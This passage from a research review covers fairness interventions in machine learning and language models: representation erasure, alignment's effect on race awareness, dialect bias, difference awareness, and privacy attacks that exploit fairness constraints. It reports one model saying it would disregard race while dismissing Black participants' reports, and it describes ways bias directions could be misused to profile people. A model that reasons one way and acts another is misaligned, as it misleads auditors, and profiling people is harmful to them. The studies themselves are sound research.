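| Applicants | Original | Subspace averaged | Subspace deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58.0% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| Black | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| Latino | 51.8% | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| White | 62.0% | 57.5% | 62.3% |

In hiring, averaging reduced the measured bias by 38%, but deleting the subspace made Gemma reject every applicant.

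The subspace found for admissions also worked for hiring. It failed when the researchers presented the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists, because Gemma then rejected almost everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace reduced bias, but so did averaging the entire layer, so little of the reduction can be attributed to the subspace itself. Transfer was even weaker for LLaMA.

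The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited one direction per attribute at every layer and word. Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at one layer, only at the last word of the prompt. A developer would at least have to test an edit on every prompt format in use.

### Reducing bias without erasing groups

A model may need to recognise groups for legitimate purposes, so two later studies tested whether bias can be separated from recognition. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested recognition by having Gemma-2-9B match names to races and genders, and tested stereotyping by having it match professions to races and genders. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's representations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They then switched off the 100 features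 in each layer that most affected the model's answers about names.

For gender, the method reduced stereotyping of professions by 6.1% and slightly improved name recognition. For race, it reduced stereotyping by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. The model could therefore still tell the groups apart. Many of the features responded to formal or technical language instead of words for groups.

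Switching off features that merely correlated with race in the profession task reduced accuracy on names by 14.5% with little benefit. The researchers also tested which level of education the model expected for each profession. Switching off the features that most affected those answers increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for most professions. Even the successful race edit increased stereotypes for janitors and carpenters while reducing them for developers and engineers.

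Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for the units that represent race in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These units were spread across the network, and some responded to words such as "Asian" while others responded to countries, languages or surnames. The researchers then asked the models to infer patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the units tied to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of these errors, while reversing those tied to countries and languages worked less well. Stronger edits made some models give unusable answers. The study did not test whether the edits change diagnoses or treatment.

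### Chest X-rays and new hospitals

Medical imaging is a harder test because a model often has to work at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang et al., Nature Medicine, 2024) found that correcting a model could close the gaps between groups at the original hospitals, but the gaps often reopened at others. The models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals.

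A plausible explanation is that a correction depends on how a group and a disease are related in the training data, and that relationship varies between hospitals. A model that relies little on group information would be less affected when the relationship changes. But the pattern comes from comparing different models, so it does not prove that erasing the information from a given model would make it fairer at a new hospital. Askari and Golnari's experiment, described earlier, is more direct evidence because erasure itself narrowed the gaps between age groups.

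Erasure can also harm the group it is meant to protect. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the information to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The scores are on the scale from 0.5 to 1:

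| | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, non-linear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the linear classifier was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with a chest tube than in those without one. The same arithmetic applies to protected attributes such as race. If a disease is more common in one group, making the groups' average scores equal lowers the scores of that group's sick members relative to everyone else's.

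The last column shows a variant that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, much as equalised odds does. It hid the tube about as well and preserved far more accuracy. Another method, which other researchers proposed for protecting medical data, made tubes easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than with no erasure.

### Reading and steering the same direction

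To remove group information, a developer first has to find it, which requires examples labelled by group. Anyone who can then compute the correction can also record a guess at each person's group, because the calculation includes one. In Karvonen and Marks's formula, u · v − b measures how far a candidate lies from the midpoint between two races, and its sign is a guess at the candidate's race. The estimate g(x) in LEACE does the same for gender.

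A developer could move candidates away from the midpoint instead of towards it. Nguyen and Tan warn that someone could use their race subspace to manipulate decisions. Hu and colleagues' edits made the models better at naming patients' race, which would help someone profile those patients. Researchers have also reduced bias by strengthening a model's awareness of race, as the next section describes.

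The directions make information already in the model easier to use, though using them requires access to its internals. Karvonen and Marks derived theirs from synthetic texts, and the edit still worked on real CVs that revealed race only through a college. The same directions could probably help an employer guess the race of applicants who had chosen not to state it.

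## What alignment training does to race in language models

Most of the methods in the last section reduced bias by hiding race or gender from a model. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead reduced stereotyping by making an aligned language model register race again. When a prompt was ambiguous, the aligned model had been less likely than its unaligned counterpart to register race, and its answers had been more stereotyped.

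### Explicit and implicit bias

Sun and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. The base version had only been pretrained. The aligned version had the same pretraining followed by alignment training, so any difference between them comes from the alignment training.

The 9,232 prompts were based on psychological tests of stereotypes. Each contains the words "black" and "white" with a negative and a positive item, such as a weapon and a harmless object, or a word for guilt and one for innocence. An explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that, for example, black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". An implicit prompt lists "walkman" and "grenade" and asks the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word only once. The two kinds of prompt closely match in length and content.

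A fair model would reject the explicit statements. In the implicit task, it would pair "black" with the negative item half of the time.

| Share of biased answers | Fair model | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 0% | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Implicit prompts | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An audit with only explicit prompts would have concluded that alignment had almost eliminated the bias.

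Two variations of the implicit prompts suggested that the difference may have arisen because the aligned model treated the bare words "black" and "white" as colours. When Sun and colleagues replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the model linked the Black names to the negative item only 38.5% of the time. When they told it to consider black and white purely as colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as without that instruction.

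### The race-blind score

To check this, Sun and colleagues looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching, which copies a representation from one run of a model into another:

1. The model reads a question that asks whether the word "something" refers to race or colour. The researchers record the probability of each answer.
2. The model reads one of the test prompts, and the researchers save its representation of "black" or "white" at one layer.
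3. The model reads the question again, but with the saved representation in place of the one for "something".

If the saved representation contains the idea of race, the answer "race" should become more likely. The researchers repeated this for every layer and averaged the results:

race-blind score = average change in P(colour) − average change in P(race)

If patching raises the probability of "colour" by 10 percentage points and lowers that of "race" by 9, the score is 0.19. A positive score means the model represents the word more as a colour than as a race, and a negative score means the reverse.

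| Words in the prompt | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| Names that signal race | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |

In the implicit prompts, the aligned model represented "black" and "white" as colours, whether or not the prompt described them that way, so by this measure alignment weakened its representation of race. With names, however, the aligned model represented race far more strongly than the base model did.

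Sun and colleagues also had the 70B models describe their own representations of "black" and "white" in words. The aligned model gave 74% fewer descriptions involving race than the base model on implicit prompts and 60% fewer on explicit prompts, so the decline was not limited to ambiguous contexts.

Their explanation is that alignment teaches a model to avoid biased answers when race is at issue. If the model does not register race, this training has no effect, and the associations from pretraining determine the answer.

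### Adding race awareness

If this explanation is right, making the model represent race should reduce its bias. Sun and colleagues saved the aligned 8B model's representations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model read implicit prompts. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2% on average. The largest drop was for weapons, from 90% to 57.5%. The insertion worked best in early layers and did little or nothing after layer 18.

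They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" refer to race. Fine-tuning only the first 20 of its 32 layers cut implicit bias to 42.3% and explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning every layer reduced explicit bias to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time. That rate was 0.7% before fine-tuning and 3.7% when only the first 20 layers were fine-tuned.

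### Other explanations for the results

The rise in implicit bias may be weak evidence of how the model treats Black people. If the aligned model interprets "black" as a colour, it may be repeating colour symbolism, in which black often stands for danger or evil. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This is a reasonable test of whether an answer could offend or harm a reader, but a model can fail it without judging Black people more harshly. When the test used names, which made race clear, the aligned model's score was below the neutral 50%.

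The base model's answers may also have been noisier, because base models are not trained to follow instructions. Random answers would score about 50% on both tests, and the base model scored 49.6% on one and 64.1% on the other. Alignment may have made an existing association appear more consistently in the model's answers.

The race-blind scores have a similar problem. The base model's scores hardly differ between names and colours, although a model of this size can surely tell "DeShawn" from a colour. It may represent the difference but be bad at answering the question about race and colour. A linear probe, trained separately on each model, would not depend on the models' answers.

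The proposed mechanism also fits the 8B model imperfectly, because the model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts even after alignment. Its safeguards were therefore weak when the question was openly about stereotypes. The fine-tuning may have added new safeguards as well as awareness of race, since its example answers describe discrimination and unequal treatment.

Finally, the experiment covers one model family and one ambiguous pair of words. Alignment training also has many aims, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from training against bias.

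Results from other models do not clearly repeat the pattern. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security, tested seven models on nine types of bias. GPT-5.4-mini gave more biased answers to explicit questions than on a less obvious test, sentence completion. When asked directly which group should receive authority or resources, it refused 22.9% of the time and otherwise always chose the stereotypical group. When completing sentences, it refused only 1.6% of the time, but only 57% of its answers were stereotypical. Models were also more likely to refuse to link a racial group to something negative (13.6%) than to something positive (3.4%), which suggests that safeguards respond to how offensive an answer would look.

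### Dialect as a clue to race

Users rarely ask a model to sort words into "black" and "white", but many requests contain clues to the writer's race, such as dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested twelve language models with texts in African American English and Standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models what a person who says such a thing tends to be like, and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

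The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans recorded in a series of surveys going back to 1933. When the prompts mentioned African Americans directly, the associations were much more positive.

To see what alignment contributes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated how favourable the models' top five adjectives were, from −2 to 2:

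| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The second change is small enough to be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden stereotypes. The gap widened because the open stereotypes improved, and there is no clear evidence that the hidden ones got worse. GPT-3.5 also differs from GPT-3 in ways other than human feedback, and those differences may have contributed.

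Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs.

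These results show that decisions depend on dialect, but the models may not be inferring race as an intermediate step. They could be biased against nonstandard language in general. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with Appalachian English and with texts containing random errors, and concluded that a general bias could not adequately explain the stereotypes. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) contains more direct evidence on whether models infer race. Claude Haiku gave speakers of African American English names such as Deshawn and Jamal, which it never gave to speakers of Standard American English. The study used only 15 pairs of sentences.

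Newer research suggests that race is only part of the explanation. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, had ten open models judge speakers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. They added standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin, which people often regard as "broken English". Compared with Standard American English, both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin made negative adjectives more likely, while standard Nigerian English made them less likely. If the models had reacted only to signs that a speaker was Black, both Nigerian varieties should have fared badly.

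The effects were small, only modestly larger than those from replacing the dialect with a trivial detail, such as whether the person likes red or blue. The models also linked Nigerian Pidgin more strongly to both "loud" and "quiet", which is hard to explain as a stereotype. Text in the two penalised dialects was much harder for the models to predict, so part of the effect may come from unfamiliarity. A language model wrote the Nigerian Pidgin sentences, although native speakers checked them.

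A model's bias also depends on how the question is posed. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against African American English grew when a model rated both dialect versions of a tweet side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. This appears to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they asked openly about African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect. Alignment training may keep a model from insulting a racial group without removing its bias against that group's dialect.

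Alignment could add to dialect bias. Developers often train the main model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues found in *Rejected Dialects* (2025) that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African American English than for those in mainstream English. The reward models often gave African American English lower scores, and favoured mainstream replies even when the user had written in African American English. A model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect. This fits the finding in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) that all six models tested preferred to continue African American English texts in Standard American English. However, pretraining alone could produce the same preference.

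### The missing before-and-after study

No published study appears to have probed a chat model for race before and after training aimed specifically at reducing bias.

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to give both dialect versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the Standard American English version. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons. They measured the model's ratings and the probabilities behind them, but not how easily a probe could read dialect from its representations. Their results therefore don't show whether the model stopped distinguishing the dialects or kept distinguishing them and learned to raise the scores for one, as the fair face classifiers did for one gender.

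Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed models before and after debiasing, with mixed results, but they studied gender in encoders. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, examined race in a chat model in a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave an aligned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a White person. The model approved both groups at the same rate, yet the average difference between its representations of the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that aligned models register race from names. But the study did not compare the aligned model with its base model, so it does not show whether alignment strengthened the difference or merely failed to remove it.

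In a conclusive experiment, researchers would align several copies of one base model, changing only the share of training examples that concern bias. They would then train the same kind of probe on every copy, using texts that signal race through names, dialect or ambiguous words. Lohaus and colleagues did the equivalent for image classifiers by varying the weight of the fairness penalty.

### The case for recognising groups

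If alignment does make models overlook race in some contexts, this is a problem only where they should notice it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that they often should. Their examples include a model that wrongly said US military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Google's Gemini producing images of racially diverse Nazis. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike.

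Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer treats two groups differently. For example, a synagogue may prefer Jewish candidates for some positions, and a Lakota tribal member may wear a war bonnet to a party where a White guest should probably not. In the other half, the right answer treats both groups the same. Two measures summarise the results:

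difference awareness = correct answers that single out a group ÷ 1,000

contextual awareness = correct answers that single out a group ÷ (those answers + answers that single out a group when they shouldn't)

Suppose a model correctly singles out a group in 800 of the 1,000 cases where it should, but also singles one out in 800 cases where it should treat both groups the same. It scores 0.8 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness. A more cautious model that singles out a group correctly 300 times and wrongly 30 times scores 0.3 on difference awareness and 0.91 on contextual awareness.

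Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Across the ten models tested, more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Prompts that told models to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in almost every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it said that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but also made models more likely to single out groups when they shouldn't.

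Models may be able to recognise relevant differences between groups but still default to equal treatment. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether a situation called for different treatment before asking for a decision. Of the five methods they compared, this one gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 tests. But several models said "different" almost every time. Llama 3 8B did so for at least 98.9% of the questions in every set, although "different" was the right answer to only 50% of them. In two of the four sets, giving models the correct answer to the first question hardly changed their decisions. The method makes models more willing to distinguish between groups, but there is less evidence that it helps them judge when they should.

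### The case for blindness

Many of Wang and colleagues' questions have no neutral answer. In one set, they count "yes" as the correct answer to whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, but many people reject affirmative action on principle. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold different values and should choose the sets that suit their purpose. They also acknowledge that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and can make group differences seem natural and fixed. A developer who serves people with opposing views may reasonably prefer a model that follows a rule of equal treatment to one that decides case by case when race matters.

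Equal treatment is also easier to check. An auditor can change the name on an application and see whether the result changes, but to test difference awareness, somebody has to decide the right answer for every context. US law generally requires equal treatment of individuals in decisions such as hiring, and Wang and colleagues note that recent legal trends favour it.

A model that takes account of race must also identify it correctly. Names and dialects are unreliable guides. Estimates of voters' race from their names and addresses contain errors, for example, so a correction based on such cues will often reach the wrong people. It may also go too far. Aligned models have favoured Black and female candidates in some hiring tests, and Karvonen and Marks closed those gaps by hiding race and gender from the models. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' success because the tasks differ.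 Screening CVs doesn't require knowing a candidate's race, but interpreting an ambiguous word requires considering its possible meanings, including racial ones.

The strongest recent evidence against blindness concerns how models put it into practice. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had current models from OpenAI and Anthropic play a game in which they guessed which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant drew a chip from the same urn and reported its colour, and the model rated the report's reliability, with 1 meaning complete trust and 0.5 meaning the report was worthless. The reports were true 80% of the time, however the participant was described.

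OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, produced these results:

| Participant described as | Reports rated worthless | Average rating of the other reports | Average rating of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 46% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| White | 9% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The model often wrote that it would not take race into account, then ignored what the person had reported. In an audit that left out these cases, the model would have appeared to favour Black participants slightly. When Arnold and colleagues instructed it to treat the description as irrelevant, it dismissed between 63% and 93% of the reports in every group, including participants with no description.

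The response depended on the word used for a participant's race. When Luna dismissed reports from "Black" participants, it mentioned their identity as a reason 65% of the time. In Spanish, it often did so for "afrodescendiente" but never for "negro", the ordinary translation of "Black". This gives some support to Sun and colleagues' idea that safeguards depend on whether a model recognises a word as racial.

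Defenders of race-blindness can reply that Luna applied the principle badly, since a model can ignore a person's race without ignoring what the person says. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never dismissed a report, although it trusted Black participants slightly more than White ones. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, dismissed White participants' reports more often than Black participants'. Arnold and colleagues did not test unaligned versions, so they cannot confirm that alignment caused any of these results.

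Feedback reduced the racial gap in trust more than instructions did. In a longer version of the game, the researchers scored each rating and showed the model after every round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and White participants with identical records had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations.

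## Whether fair models reveal more about the people they judge

If a model represents group membership more clearly, outsiders might find it easier to infer which groups people belong to. How much an outsider can learn from a fair model depends on what they are looking for and which parts of the model they can see.

### What an outsider might look for

Suppose a bank has trained a fair credit model on the records of past customers. An outsider could try to learn three things:

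- **The group of a person whom the model judges.** The outsider sees an applicant's result and guesses the applicant's race. Researchers call this an attribute inference attack.
- **The groups of people in the training data.** The outsider has the past customers' records without the column for race, and tries to fill it in.
- **Whether a person was in the training data.** This is a membership inference attack. If a model's training data came from criminal defendants, membership alone reveals that somebody has been a defendant.

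Companies that offer a model over the internet usually expose only its outputs. If a company publishes the model itself, or somebody steals it, outsiders can also read its representations. An attribute attack on a representation is essentially a probe.

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, count an attack as a privacy risk only if the attacker learns something they could not have learned without the model. An attacker who knows an applicant's surname and address might correctly guess the applicant's race without the model, so the model leaks only what it adds to that guess.

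### Why parity limits what one answer reveals

Researchers usually score attribute attacks by balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's accuracy on women and on men. An attacker who always guesses "man" scores 50%, even if 90% of the people are men.

An attacker who sees only a "yes" or "no" has four possible strategies. Always guessing "woman" and always guessing "man" both score 50%. Guessing "woman" after a "yes" and "man" after a "no" gives:

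balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(yes | woman) + P(no | man)] = ½ × [1 + P(yes | woman) − P(yes | man)]

The fourth strategy reverses the guesses, which reverses the sign of the difference. Aalmoes and colleagues therefore prove that the best attack scores:

½ × (1 + gap between the groups' selection rates)

The pymetrics models' selection rates for White and Black applicants differed by 5.8 percentage points, so someone who saw only a recommendation could tell the two groups apart with a balanced accuracy of at most 52.9%. Under exact demographic parity, the limit is 50%, the same as guessing.

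This limit applies only to an attacker who knows nothing else about the person. Someone who knows an applicant's qualifications can learn more from a fair decision than from an unfair one. In the earlier worked example, applicants of types B and C were equally qualified, and the most accurate fair rule accepted type C but not type B. A former colleague who knows how qualified such an applicant is and hears that the applicant was accepted can infer an 80% chance that the applicant belongs to group 1. The rule without a fairness constraint accepted both types, so the colleague would have learned nothing from the same news.

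Parity in decisions also does not limit what a score reveals. If every woman scores 0.4 or 0.6 and every man scores 0.1 or 0.9, a model with a cut-off of 0.5 can select half of each group, but the scores identify everyone's gender. Aalmoes and colleagues show that a score reveals nothing about group membership only if scores have the same distribution in both groups.

Parity doesn't measure a model's internal state. When Lohaus and colleagues trained face classifiers to be fair, gender became easier to read from the classifiers' last layer as they came closer to parity.

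Equalised odds protects group membership less at the output, because it allows selection rates to differ between groups. In the first section's example, the 22-point gap under equalised odds lets someone guess a person's group from the model's answer with a balanced accuracy of 61%. A perfect model also satisfies equalised odds, but its 40-point gap raises this to 70%, so better predictions can reveal more about people's groups. In three of the datasets that Aalmoes and colleagues studied, the share of positive labels differed between groups by 5 to 27 points, so even a perfect model's answers would allow at most 52.5% to 63.5%.

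### Tests of the limit

Aalmoes and colleagues tested these results with neural networks that never received race or sex as an input. The attacker had data on other people whose race and sex were known, and used it to learn how the network's outputs differed between groups. Earlier attacks guessed whichever group seemed more than 50% likely, which often meant naming the larger group every time. The new attack adjusted this cut-off. These are its balanced accuracies before any fairness training:

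| Dataset | Race, from the answer | Race, from the score | Sex, from the answer | Sex, from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records (income) | 56% | 61% | 58% | 68% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 62% | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| MEPS (use of medical services) | 53% | 60% | 55% | 62% |
| LFW, photographs of faces (age over 35) | 61% | 61% | 78% | 79% |

The researchers then trained the networks towards demographic parity, either by reweighting the training examples until the selection rates matched or by adversarial training. Both methods brought the attacks' accuracy close to 50%. Reweighting reduced the networks' own accuracy by 15% on the census data and 5% on the medical data. The protection also held when the network was trained on Alabama's census records and the attacker on those of other states.

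In an earlier paper, *DIKAIOS* (2022), the same researchers were less optimistic about the same kinds of fairness training. They found that the training's effect on attribute leakage varied greatly with the groups' proportions in the data, and called it unpredictable. The two papers are compatible if training sometimes falls short of parity, because the mathematical limit depends on the gap that remains after training.

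Some systems also explain their decisions, for example by showing how much each part of an application contributed to the score. Parity in decisions does not limit what these explanations reveal, and they can leak more than the decisions do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on explanations, describes experiments on four datasets and four types of model in which explanations revealed race or sex better than predictions alone, even when the attribute was missing from the data.

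### Comparing a fair model with its predecessor

*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, by Tian, Zhang and colleagues, covers both outputs and internal states. The researchers trained small image networks on three collections of faces. On CelebA, the networks predicted whether a person was smiling, and on UTKFace and FairFace, whether the person was White. Gender was the protected attribute. To create bias, they sampled the training photographs so the majority group outnumbered the minority nine to one. They then trained fair versions with fair mixup, a method that blends examples from the two groups.

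They attacked the biased network, the fair network, and both together. This table shows how often each attack identified gender correctly:

| Dataset | What the attacker sees | Biased network | Fair network | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Outputs | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| CelebA | Internal state | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| UTKFace | Outputs | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| UTKFace | Internal state | 84.5% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
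| FairFace | Outputs | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |
| FairFace | Internal state | 68.3% | 67.8% | 73.6% |

The fair networks resisted both kinds of attack better than the biased ones. For attacks on the output, resistance improved substantially on CelebA and UTKFace. The score of 47.5% is worse than guessing, so an attacker who reversed every answer would have been right 52.5% of the time. On UTKFace, an attacker could still correctly infer gender from the fair network's outputs 57% of the time.

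The internal results hardly changed. On CelebA, the half-point drop is within the variation between runs. However, Tian and colleagues also tested four other combinations, with wavy hair, heavy make-up or race as the protected attribute, and the internal attack was less accurate on the fair network in all seven, by 0.4 to 1.3 points.

An attacker who saw both networks' outputs did far better on CelebA than one who saw only one network's. Suppose a man's score falls from 0.7 to 0.6 after fairness training, while a woman's rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Their fair scores are identical, but the direction of the change reveals each person's gender. An attacker who saw both outputs could detect the kind of gender-dependent shift that Lohaus and colleagues found between their ordinary and fair networks.

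Part of the improvement may come from having two networks, whose errors partly cancel out. A pair of biased networks would be a useful control. But on CelebA, the attack worked better the more the two networks differed in fairness, which suggests that the fairness correction itself revealed gender. This pattern did not hold across datasets, since fairness training narrowed the gap in error rates most on FairFace, where comparing the outputs revealed least.

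An attacker could get both sets of outputs by querying an online service before and after an update. Tian and colleagues suggest that the attacker could report the bias and wait for the company to correct it. To defend against this, a company could give only yes-or-no answers, round its scores or withhold the old model's results.

A developer could also train with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any single record affects the model. In one test on CelebA, this reduced the accuracy of the attack on both networks from 75.2% to 57.3% when it used their outputs and from 87.6% to 67.1% when it used their internal states. The noise also made the networks worse at their main task.

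### Why two studies of the same photographs disagree

At the output, there is no conflict with the experiments of Lohaus and colleagues, because equalising scores between groups makes a score less informative about gender. The conflict concerns internal states. Both teams trained networks to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. Lohaus and colleagues found that fairness training made gender up to 18 points easier for a probe to identify, while Tian and colleagues found a drop of half a point. Their experiments differed in several ways:

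| | Lohaus and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness method | Penalty on the gap in average scores | Blending examples from the two groups |
| Main measure of fairness | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
| Training photographs | CelebA's own mix | Skewed nine to one |
| Layer tested | The last one before the score | An earlier one, with three layers after it |

Differences in the fairness criterion and the training data may together explain much of the disagreement. When the training data link smiling to one gender, information about gender helps predict the label, so ordinary training favours keeping it. Equalised odds removes that incentive, because a network that recognises smiles perfectly already satisfies the criterion. In the experiments of Lohaus and colleagues, gender was less useful for ordinary training, but it helped the network satisfy demographic parity.

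The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The fair networks of Tian and colleagues were more accurate than the biased ones in all seven combinations. For smiling, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.5%. Fairness usually lowers accuracy when a network has to correct for a real difference between groups, but these networks were tested on balanced photographs, where a network becomes more accurate when it stops using gender as a shortcut.

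Unlike a penalty on the final scores, blending examples from the two groups is meant to make the representation itself more neutral, so it is closer to the methods that remove group information. Tian and colleagues also tried reweighting, adversarial training and fairness constraints, but for those networks they reported the accuracy only of attribute attacks that used the outputs.

The choice of layer matters because only the last layer has to encode gender in the simple form that the final step can use. Tian and colleagues tested an earlier layer, where gender can remain in a more complicated form because later layers can still process it. Their attack model may also have been more powerful than a linear probe, which would make it less sensitive to whether gender had become easier to read.

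With fairness training, the internal attack lost 1.2 points when the ratio was 95 to 5 and 1.4 points when it was 70 to 30. If skewed data were the main reason that the biased networks kept information about gender, the loss should have been smaller at the milder skew. Neither study changed the fairness method, the criterion, the data and the layer one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A direct test would be to train the same network with both methods on the same photographs and probe every layer.

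### The groups of people in the training data

An attacker can use a claim that a model is fair to help infer people's protected attributes. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, studied an attacker who knows everything about the people in the training data except one protected attribute. The attacker first guesses that attribute using a classifier trained on other people's data, then adjusts the guesses so that the model's fairness, calculated from them, matches what its owner claims.

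Suppose the model selected 500 of 1,000 people in the training data, and the attacker guesses that 500 of the 1,000 are women. According to these guesses, the model selected 200 women and 300 men. If the model satisfies demographic parity, some of the guesses must be wrong. The attacker has to change at least 100 of them, by relabeling selected men as women or rejected women as men. The attacker changes the ones that seemed least certain.

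Ferry and colleagues tested this on models that used a separate cut-off for each group. The table shows how many people's attributes the attacker identified correctly before and after the correction:

| Dataset and attribute | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 81.4% → 85.8% | 80.7% → 84.0% |
| Health insurance in Texas (age) | 86.0% → 87.5% | 86.0% → 86.1% |
| Income in Texas (race) | 71.5% → 76.4% | 68.8% → 73.5% |

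The attacker already had the model's decisions when making the first guesses, so the improvement came from knowing the fairness constraint. The correction helped less when the researchers trained models with looser constraints.

Aalmoes and colleagues object that an attacker would rarely know how a developer had made a model fair. But the attacker needs to know only the fairness criterion, not the training method. Ferry and colleagues also tested an attacker who had to infer the criterion by picking the one the model came closest to satisfying on other data. For models trained towards demographic parity, the attacker identified the criterion in 80% to 100% of runs and still guessed race correctly 75.4% of the time.

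Differential privacy does little to prevent the correction, because the attack relies on a fact about whole groups rather than individual records. Ferry and colleagues note that knowing the exact size of a gap would narrow the possibilities further, so publishing an unfair model's gap could also help an attacker.

The attack requires nearly complete records of the training data, which few outsiders would have. A business partner or an employee with access to the records but not to the protected attribute could more plausibly carry it out.

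A related attack tries to learn the overall make-up of the training data, such as the share of women. Aalmoes and colleagues cite research that found fairness training makes this easier. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) is more favourable to fairness training. It derives a limit on the leakage based on how far a model departs from equalised odds, and shows that the limit holds separately for each protected attribute when a model is fair for several at once.

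### Whether a person was in the training data

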